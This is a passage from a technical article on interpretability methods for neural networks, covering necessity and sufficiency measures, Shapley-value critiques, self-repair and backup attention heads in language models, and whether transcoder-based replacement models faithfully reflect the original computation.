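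Mueller found a similar gap in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. A learned feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number appeared in the circuit with nothing feeding into it. He reran the search with that feature's activation, instead of the model's prediction, as the output to explain. The new search found features in layer 0 that detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 that detect sequences of numbers, and features in layer 2 that detect increasing sequences. It also found features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the particular prompts more than how the model counts.

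The number of causes depends on which output a researcher chooses to explain. If researchers count only components that affect the final prediction, the list is short but may leave out how the model built its intermediate results, while including everything that affects any intermediate result could make the list too long to be useful. Mueller recommends keeping at least some of the causes of intermediate results, and using varied prompts to remove those that matter only for a few inputs.

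He also warns that an arrow from A to B and another from B to the output in a circuit diagram do not imply that A affects the output. They would if A could set B to any of its possible values and every path from A to the output ran through B. Individual neurons rarely meet these conditions, because many other neurons influence B and many paths bypass B.

### A majority vote

One throw is enough to break a bottle, but some outputs need several components at once. Suppose nine components are all on, and the output is 1 if at least five of them are on. Ablating a component turns it off.

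Ablating any one component leaves eight votes, and the output stays at 1. None of the 255 ways to ablate one to four components changes the output, but ablating any five turns it to 0. Any five components also form a sufficient set, and there are 126 ways to choose them. So N = 0, K = 5 and D = 9.

Each component has a Shapley value of 1/9. If we switch the components on one at a time in random order, the output changes when we switch on the fifth, and every component is equally likely to be fifth. At a share of 90 percent, the explanation size E is 9, because eight components account for only 88.9 percent of the total.

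Testing in both directions works for the two rocks but fails here. With all nine components off, activating one adds a single vote, which doesn't change the output. A greedy search can find a sufficient set. If we ablate components one after another without restoring them, the output stays the same through four ablations and changes at the fifth, so the five components left after the fourth ablation are sufficient. But which five they are depends only on the order in which we ablate the components.

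Changing the number of votes required leaves the Shapley values as they were:

| Votes required | Shapley value of each | E | N | K | D | Fewest ablations that change the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 of 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 of 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 of 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 9 of 9 | 1/9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether a system needs only one of its parts, no matter which, or all of them. The right length for an explanation of the majority vote depends on the question, because no component is necessary, five are sufficient, and all nine can make a difference.

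The answer also depends on whether the question is about one input or many. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) builds on two probabilities defined by Pearl. The probability that x is a necessary cause of y is the chance that y would not have occurred without x, given that both occurred. The probability that x is a sufficient cause of y is the chance that y would have occurred with x, given that neither occurred.

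Suppose that each of the nine components is on or off with equal probability. If one component is on and the output is 1, at least four of the other eight must also be on to make a majority, which can happen in 163 ways. Turning the component off changes the output only in the 70 of these with exactly four others on, so its probability of necessity is 70/163, or 43 percent, even though no single component is necessary when all nine are on. The probability of sufficiency is the same by symmetry.

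### Short explanations of single decisions

People affected by a model usually want an explanation of one decision. Sun and colleagues measure the length of such an explanation with the count introduced earlier, which they call the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). In one of their examples, a model rates a loan applicant as high risk. The applicant rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. They compare this applicant with a reference applicant whom the model rates as low risk. The reference applicant has a mortgage, wants to borrow $5,000 to $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree.

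- SEV⁺ starts from the reference and fills in the real applicant's features until the rating becomes high. The loan size is enough, so SEV⁺ = 1.
- SEV⁻ starts from the real applicant and fills in reference values until the rating becomes low. No single change is enough, but changing the loan size and either of the other features is, so SEV⁻ = 2.

These facts determine the model's rating for all eight combinations. It gives a high rating if the loan is large, or if the applicant both rents and has only a high-school education. This applicant meets both conditions, so the rating is overdetermined, with N = 0, K = 1 and D = 3. If the bank says that the loan was too large, its explanation is true and as short as possible, but the applicant will get the same rating after asking for a smaller loan.

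On a German credit dataset with 20 features, Sun and colleagues found that four types of classifier had an average SEV⁺ between 1.00 and 1.10 and an average SEV⁻ between 1.29 and 1.74. Low averages did not require sparse models. On an income dataset, a logistic regression with almost no zero coefficients had an average SEV⁺ of 2.30, not much higher than the 1.95 of a version in which 88 percent of the coefficients were zero. Penalizing long explanations during training lowered the average to 1.00 with no zero coefficients.

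Attribution scores were a poor guide to the shortest explanation. On a criminal-recidivism dataset, the researchers changed features in order of their SHAP or LIME scores until the decision flipped. On average, this meant changing about half of the model's seven features, more than were needed when they searched directly for the smallest set. As the loan example shows, changing a high-scoring feature may have little effect on a decision that other features still support.

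### From sufficiency to necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, put the two kinds of explanation on one scale. Let f_S be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest come from a reference distribution. Let f_rest be the average output when S is replaced and the rest keep their values, and f_∅ the average when everything is replaced. The method looks for a set of limited size that minimises

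α |f(x) − f_S| + (1 − α) |f_rest − f_∅|

The first term is small if S alone preserves the output, which makes S sufficient. The second is small if the model without S does no better than it would with no information, which makes S necessary. This sense of "necessary" is stricter than the criterion for the count N, where a component only has to change the output noticeably. Setting α to 1 leaves only the sufficiency term, and setting it to 0 leaves only the necessity term.

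In the loan example, a high rating is 1, a low rating is 0, and the replacement values come from the reference applicant. Loan size alone makes the first term 0, but the second is 1 because the other two features still produce a high rating, so the total is 1 − α. Loan size and housing together make both terms 0. The one-feature explanation is therefore perfect at the sufficient end of the scale, where α = 1, and gets steadily worse as α decreases.

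Bharti and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the examples they show, the sufficient sets covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, because one area was enough for the model to detect bleeding. The necessary sets covered at least part of every area. A doctor who saw only a sufficient set might conclude that the model had missed the other areas.

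In one scan, masking the necessary set lowered the prediction to about 0.64, the model's output for an average image. The masking removed the evidence specific to that patient, but it would not reverse the diagnosis if any prediction above 0.5 is classified as bleeding.

The researchers also tested integrated gradients and three other attribution methods on 20 of these scans, keeping the pixels that scored above various thresholds. Many of the resulting sets were sufficient, but none was necessary. Results were similar for 100 photographs and a network that recognises smiles. So even if a few pixels hold most of the attribution and preserve the prediction, other pixels may produce the same prediction without them.

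The smile experiment is harder to interpret. The sufficient set was the mouth, yet when the researchers removed the mouth and had a generative model redraw it from the rest of the face, the classifier still detected a smile. They conclude that the eyes and dimples matter too. But the generative model had drawn a new smile to match the eyes. A classifier that used only the mouth would have given the same result, so this may be another case of mistaking correlations in the data for dependence in the model.

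### Logical relevance and Shapley values

The dispute over Shapley values introduced earlier also centres on sufficient sets. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples has four binary features. The output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. When all four features are 1, the output is 0.

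Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output whatever x₄ is, and no other minimal set does so. By their definition, x₄ is therefore irrelevant. To calculate its Shapley value, they average the output over both values of every absent feature:

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are fixed at 1 | Average output, x₄ absent | Average output, x₄ = 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
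| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to be added at each of the four stages, so its score is the average of the differences, 11/64 or about 0.17. The scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the other three features each score −23/192, or about −0.12. x₄ therefore has the largest score, although it is the only irrelevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with this property exist for any number of features from four upwards. *Explainability is NOT a Game* checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features and found an input with this property for only 1.9 percent of them. For 62 percent of the functions, at least one input produced a milder conflict, in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one. Trained classifiers may differ greatly from a list of all possible functions, so neither figure measures how often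 a real explanation would mislead.

As in the earlier classifier with three rules, the irrelevant feature, x₄, can still affect the output, because it determines the output whenever exactly one of the other features is 0. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* shows that once a set of features guarantees the prediction, adding another feature changes the average by 0, as in the last row of the table. The Shapley value of x₄ therefore comes entirely from sets that do not yet guarantee the prediction, so the two measures capture different properties.

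That justifies the score but not its use as a short explanation. An explanation with only the top-scoring feature would keep x₄, but conditioning on x₄ = 1 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, further from the actual prediction of 0.

The reverse conflict, in which a relevant feature scores 0, can arise when the feature acts as a switch. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* considers a function that outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0, with all three features at 1. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees the output, but fixing x₂ alone does not, so x₁ is relevant. Its Shapley value is still 0, because fixing x₁ raises the average output by ¼ if only x₂ is known, lowers it by ¼ if only x₃ is known, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Changing x₁ alone has no effect here because x₂ and x₃ are equal, but it would change the output if they differed.

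The paper suggests scoring features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for smaller sets. Irrelevant features always score 0, but the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. In the majority vote, each component appears in 70 of the 126 sets, so all nine would again score equally, and the scores would not show that five are enough.

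## Self-repair in language models

When researchers ablate one component of a language model, later components often change their outputs in a way that offsets part of the damage, an effect known as self-repair. A component can therefore have a high attribution score and a small ablation effect, while another appears to do little until the first is ablated. This is direct evidence against the third premise, that effects measured one component at a time reveal the effects of changing several together. The cause of self-repair is less clear. Later components may take over the lost function, or they may have already been counteracting the ablated component and stop when its output is removed.

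### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example comes from the indirect-object task. The model reads that Mary and John visit a store and John hands over a drink, and it should name "Mary" as the recipient. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small does this, using its 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They mainly measured the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It was positive in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples.

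The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The three main name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits its loss when it is wrong.

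When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads began to copy the correct name to the output, which they did not normally do in the intact model. They called these heads backup name movers and warned that they complicate the search for a complete circuit, because researchers find different structure once some components are gone.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes under resample ablation of the layer, including changes caused by the responses of later layers.

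For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, and the two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablation removes a layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Later MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top answer, lowered it less.

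McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, although the compensation was usually incomplete. Dropout cannot explain the effect, because the model was trained without it. That technique randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would give a model an obvious reason to learn backups.

These results include two kinds of compensation. Suppose a layer adds 3 to the logit directly. When an experimenter ablates it, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later MLP layer's contribution rises from −2 to −1. Each change restores 1, so the total effect of the ablation is only 1. The attention layer now adds more to the logit, while the MLP layer subtracts less from it. The total effect would be the same if either layer had restored the whole 2 by itself.

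Normalisation can also produce self-repair. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10 percent, every remaining contribution grows by 11 percent, even if no other component responds. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) attributes part of the effect to normalisation and part to a few MLP neurons that normally erase an earlier head's output. It concludes that self-repair is partial and noisy, and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

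### Removing the name movers and their backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 small to measure the compensation more exactly. They call the three main name movers the primary heads and compare them with eight documented backups. On their prompts, the intact margin averaged 2.57. Setting the outputs of all three primary heads to zero lowered it only to 2.29. The heads' direct contributions to the margin changed much more:

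| Heads | Intact model | Primary heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

Three heads account for almost the whole margin by direct contribution, so the explanation is very sparse. Yet removing them reduces the model's margin by only 11 percent. Gong and colleagues credit the backup heads with the repair, but their figures show that the other 133 heads, which together had opposed the correct name, compensated for slightly more of the loss than the backup heads did.

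The backups still matter a great deal once the primary heads are gone:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the effects roughly add up. At a tolerance of 0.5, removing either group alone counts as no change, but removing both counts as a change, so any sufficient set of heads must include at least one of the eleven. These heads are not the whole mechanism, because without them the model keeps about half its margin and still prefers the correct name on 71 percent of prompts.

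### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed a score to find such backups. It measures how much a head's ablation effect grows after an experimenter removes a given set of primary heads, S. If z(A) stands for the model's logits after ablating the set A, the score for head u is

score(u) = size[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − size[z(∅) − z({u})]

The size of a change v in the logits is

size(v) = Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²

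averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ means that adding the same amount to every logit counts as no change, which is appropriate because it leaves the model's probabilities as they were.

A backup head has a small effect while the primary heads are present and a larger one once they are removed, so its score is positive. An irrelevant head scores 0, and so does a head that matters equally in both conditions.

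They also prove that some scores computed on the intact model cannot find a perfectly dormant backup. Their example has a primary signal q, a backup b and an irrelevant component n, all with a value of 1. The logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w

where w is a fixed change in the logits. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Ablating b therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is 0. The same is true of n, which does not appear in the formula. The two components have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect, so any score based only on these three quantities must treat them alike. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Ablating b now removes w, while ablating n still has no effect.

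For values of 0 and 1, the bracket equals max(q, b), the function for the two rocks. The Shapley value distinguishes the components, giving ½ to b and 0 to n, because it also includes cases in which q is absent. The proof therefore applies to scores that measure one component in the intact model, not to every attribution method.

Conditional co-ablation avoids the problem without testing every subset of heads. Gong and colleagues show that the change in a head's logit effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary heads, in pairs and larger groups. Their method uses 283 forward passes per prompt to score the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small. Measuring only the pairwise interactions uses 567 passes and gives slightly worse results.

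### How well the score finds backups

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads and checked where the eight documented backups fell. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Attribution patching with the GradDrop correction | 0.665 |
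| Ablation effect after removing the primary heads | 0.758 |
| Change in attribution patching score after removing the primary heads | 0.911 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. Even attribution patching improves from 0.650 to 0.911 when used this way.

Only eight of the 141 heads are backups, so a ranking with an AUC of 0.941 still makes many errors. Its top eight heads included four backups, and its top twenty included six. Backups can sometimes be found without an ablation. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked the primary heads' activity in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.93. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking uses relationships between heads and not just each head's own record.

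The labels could also have favoured the method, since Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five weakly contributing heads using only measurements from the intact model, such as whether a head attends to the correct name and copies it. Conditional co-ablation found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

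Another control tested whether any similar damage would expose the same heads. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in the logits. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Normalisation explains little of this response, because the backups kept 81 percent of the growth in their effects when the researchers held the normalisation scale at its intact values.

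To test whether the backups produce the repair, the researchers removed the primary heads and froze other heads at their normal outputs, so they could not respond to the removal. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads, which included none of the documented backups, lowered it by 1.36. These results confirm that the backups contribute to the repair and that much of it happens elsewhere.

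Results outside this circuit are weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with each head's contribution to repair averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. In eight other models, the researchers removed four heads that continue repeated sequences, plus ten more heads chosen by each method. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation caused more damage than random ones in every model, but those chosen by GradDrop caused about as much damage on average as those chosen by conditional co-ablation. Conditional co-ablation also requires the primary heads as input, so it cannot help if the initial search missed them.

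### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does not require any component to switch on. In their account, components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already responding to its signal, and their response changes when the signal does. A single full ablation cannot test this because it gives only one point on the response curve, so they varied the signal in steps.

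They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The margin is the average logit of the correct answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's tokens.

The "core" consisted of one MLP neuron in Llama 3 8B and two each in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin by 53 to 57 percent. This probably overstates how much the margin would fall if the core were removed, because the swap supplies the opposite signal, whereas removal would supply no signal.

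For a core neuron with activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a. The dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − ½λΔ

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, which doesn't favour either answer, and −1 is the partner's activation.

We can measure ordinary ablations on the same scale. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a complete reversal, and +2 on the false one, which doubles the original signal. Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if the data are balanced, but the dose can be far from 0 for a pair whose two activations are close together.

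Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component contributed to the margin at each dose. They held the core at that dose, replaced the component's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had the matching dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. For doses between −1 and 1, they describe the contribution of component r as a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_rλ

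Here E_r is a contribution to the margin, not the explanation size E. The term own_r is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ_r is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls, while one with a positive γ_r is a relay, which passes the signal on.

For example, one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B promotes "false", and on true statements both of its terms are about −0.4. The line therefore predicts contributions of −0.8 at a dose of 1, −0.4 at 0 and 0 at −1. The measured contributions were −0.77 at a dose of 1 and 0.02 at −1. When the core becomes neutral, at a dose of 0, the neuron's negative contribution halves and the margin recovers by 0.4. This looks like repair, but the neuron still favors the wrong answer.

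### How far the line holds

Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 components downstream of the cores, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They report that 68 follow the line, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a component as following the line if its slope differed reliably from zero, which does not establish that its response is linear.

Doses of ½ and −½, which the researchers tested after fitting the lines, give better evidence for the shape. The lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation in contributions at these doses, depending on the model. A quadratic curve fitted the new points much better, but it barely changed the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows a smooth response but doesn't establish that a straight line describes it best. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the line no longer applies.

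The components' weights are some evidence that the coupling exists before any ablation. In all four models, components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so it may not be specific to the response to ablation.

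The researchers also tested the account on GPT-2 small by varying the signal from the name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, and all seven offset part of the change. The negative name mover 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whichever token the model is already predicting, so it has less to suppress when the name movers' signal is weaker.

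### Recruited backups or standing opposition

The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the formula for a counterweight also describes a dormant backup:

| | own | γ | Contribution with the core intact | Contribution with the core neutral | Apparent repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pure opponent | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The backup and the opponent both have a negative slope and restore the same amount. If an experimenter then ablates the backup as well, this causes a loss of 1 because the backup is now contributing, whereas ablating the opponent causes no loss because its opposing effect is already gone.

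By this test, the eight heads in GPT-2 small are real backups. Removing them lowers the margin by 0.30 in the intact model and by 1.02 once the primary heads are gone. They also have their own access to the answer, since they attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads. But they are not fully dormant in the intact model, where they already contribute 0.57 to the margin.

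The remaining heads fit the opposition account better. As a group, they went from −0.77 to 0.39 when Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads. About two thirds of that change, the rise from −0.77 to 0, is a loss of opposition. Head 10.7 belongs to this group, and its steep slope suggests it accounts for much of the change.

The accounts also predict different responses to partial damage. If backups switch on at some threshold of damage, their effects should stay flat and then jump. If they respond continuously, their effects should grow in proportion to the damage. Gong and colleagues weakened the primary heads in four equal steps and measured the average effect of ablating a backup at each one. The effect rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

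This favours a continuous response, but the average could also rise in a straight line if each prompt had its own threshold. If those thresholds were spread evenly over the range, about a quarter of the prompts would switch at each step. Ahmad and colleagues also fit averages over hundreds of prompts, and they acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is inactive in the normal model and switches on only after an ablation.

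Head 10.6 could be such a component. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the primary heads. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable response to the core in the same head. The interventions may explain the difference. Zeroing the name movers removes their output entirely, while doses between −1 and 1 leave a mixture of the two names in place. A head that becomes active only when no name is present would respond to zeroing but not to the change of dose. The result also depends on how the replacement values are chosen, since all ten heads passed the test when Ahmad and colleagues chose those values another way.

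Raising the dose above 1 would help distinguish a component that always counteracts the signal from a backup that responds only to damage. The first should counteract a stronger signal more, while the second should not respond. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose from 1 down to −7, and Gong and colleagues only weakened the primary heads, so neither experiment tested this.

A component can have a small ablation effect without being redundant. The name movers are partly redundant because other heads can supply the same name, much as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle in the preemption case. But suppose a core component adds 3 to the output and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the core lowers the output by only 1, even though no other component takes over its job. Ablating the counterweight alone raises the output by 2, so it is a necessary component at any tolerance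 below 2, whereas a dormant backup is not. Pruning the core and its counterweight together lowers the output no more than pruning the core alone, but pruning a name mover and its backups together could destroy the behaviour.

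## Sparse circuits and replacement models that may compute differently

In the self-repair experiments, researchers ablated heads and neurons in the original model. Other studies trace a computation through a second network that imitates the original, or through a small circuit extracted by a search. Two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, so a score may be accurate for the substitute but wrong for the original. That would violate the fourth premise, that the scored units and their connections are the ones the model uses.

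### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to understand. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer, meant to separate these concepts. It is trained to predict the layer's output from its input, using many more features than the layer has neurons. A penalty during training keeps most of these features at zero on any given token.

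Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also write to later layers. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(R_ℓ x_ℓ)

where R_ℓ is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to 0. The predicted output of MLP layer ℓ combines the features from that layer and all earlier ones:

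ŷ_ℓ = W_{1→ℓ} a₁ + W_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + W_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Replacing every MLP layer with these predictions produces a replacement model. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its top next-token prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases, where the original was more than 80 percent confident.

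A match rate of one half is too low for explaining individual outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version for each prompt, called a local replacement model, and turn it into an attribution graph:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, its normalisation scales and the errors in the transcoder's predictions.
2. Run the replacement model with the attention patterns and scales frozen at the saved values, and add the saved errors back as constants.
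3. Draw an edge from each active feature s to each later feature or logit t. Its weight is a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the rate at which the input to t changes with a_s.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have the least influence on the output.

Each edge weight is gradient times input. It is exact here because freezing makes the path from one feature to the input of the next linear, so each feature's input is the sum of its incoming edge weights. For example, if two features with activations of 2 and 3 connect to a third with gradients of 1.5 and −0.5, the edge weights are 3 and −1.5, and the third feature's input is 1.5.

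To measure influence, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the values along each path to the output and adds up the paths. Two paths that cancel each other therefore both count as influential. The default setting keeps the nodes that hold about 80 percent of the total influence, so the number of nodes left is a form of explanation size. It depends heavily on the chosen share, as in this graph for completing an acronym:

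| Share of influence kept | Nodes in the graph |
|---|---|
| 95% | 236 |
| 90% | 137 |
| 80% | 55 |
| 70% | 27 |

The graph describes the local replacement model. On the chosen prompt, this model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms correct the transcoder's mistakes. The outputs would match even if the transcoder always predicted zero, since the error terms would then equal the original MLP outputs.

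The graph also leaves out some causes. Suppose a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, since the method takes the attention patterns as given. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps produce an answer. For example, Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them.

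### Testing graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model. They often set a feature to the opposite of its normal activation, because setting it to zero may have too little effect. In the graph for 36 + 59, separate paths compute the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, which changed the last digit but not the approximate size. This supports the two separate paths, but the details are less certain. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the features for the final 9 produced 91, when the last digit of 6 + 6 would make it 92.

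Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. A feature's estimated influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablating it better than direct edges or activations did.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They diverged further in later layers, especially in size.

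Ameisen and colleagues point out that agreement on a direct edge is weak evidence. Their experiments also freeze the attention patterns, so one feature affects the next through the same fixed weights that produced the edge. If feature A excites B and B excites C, the informative test is whether suppressing A weakens C. They also tended to change several features together and to use the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so a successful test is evidence for a general path through the model but not for the strength of each edge.

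### A transcoder that memorises an input

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs with a different mechanism even when the layer is very simple. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each xᵢ. Olah then made 5 percent of the training data a single repeated point, p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p:

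ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b) × p

The ordinary features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ also shifted so that they stayed inactive on p. The original layer does nothing special with p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because a faithful transcoder needs three active features to handle p, while a memorising one needs only one. Memorisation requires both a repeated point and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied how often the point was repeated and how strong the penalty was, the product of the two determined whether memorisation occurred.

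Fewer active features can come with more false causes. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the transcoder gives the right output at p because 3 − 2 = 1. In the original layer, y₁ depends only on x₁, so N, K and D are all 1. In the transcoder, the gradient of y₁ with respect to each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 1, so gradient times input gives all three the same score, and E = 3.

Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's gradients and the original layer's. This removed the memorising feature, although some ordinary features remained slightly distorted. The gradient penalty may not work as well in real models. A transcoder can adjust its gradients using features with large weights that add little to the sparsity penalty because they are barely active. Superposition also adds many small effects to a real model's gradients, and a simple explanation should probably leave them out. Olah describes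 the results as very preliminary, and they don't show how often transcoders for language models memorise inputs.

### Skipping an intermediate step

A transcoder that replaces one layer at a time can diverge only so far from the original model's computation, because it must reproduce that layer's output from that layer's input. A cross-layer transcoder can diverge further, because an early feature can write directly to a later layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests the consequences on a small network whose true circuit is known.

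The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. Its output is 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

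The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The resulting circuit goes from the inputs to i in a single step. Separate transcoders for the two layers recovered both steps.

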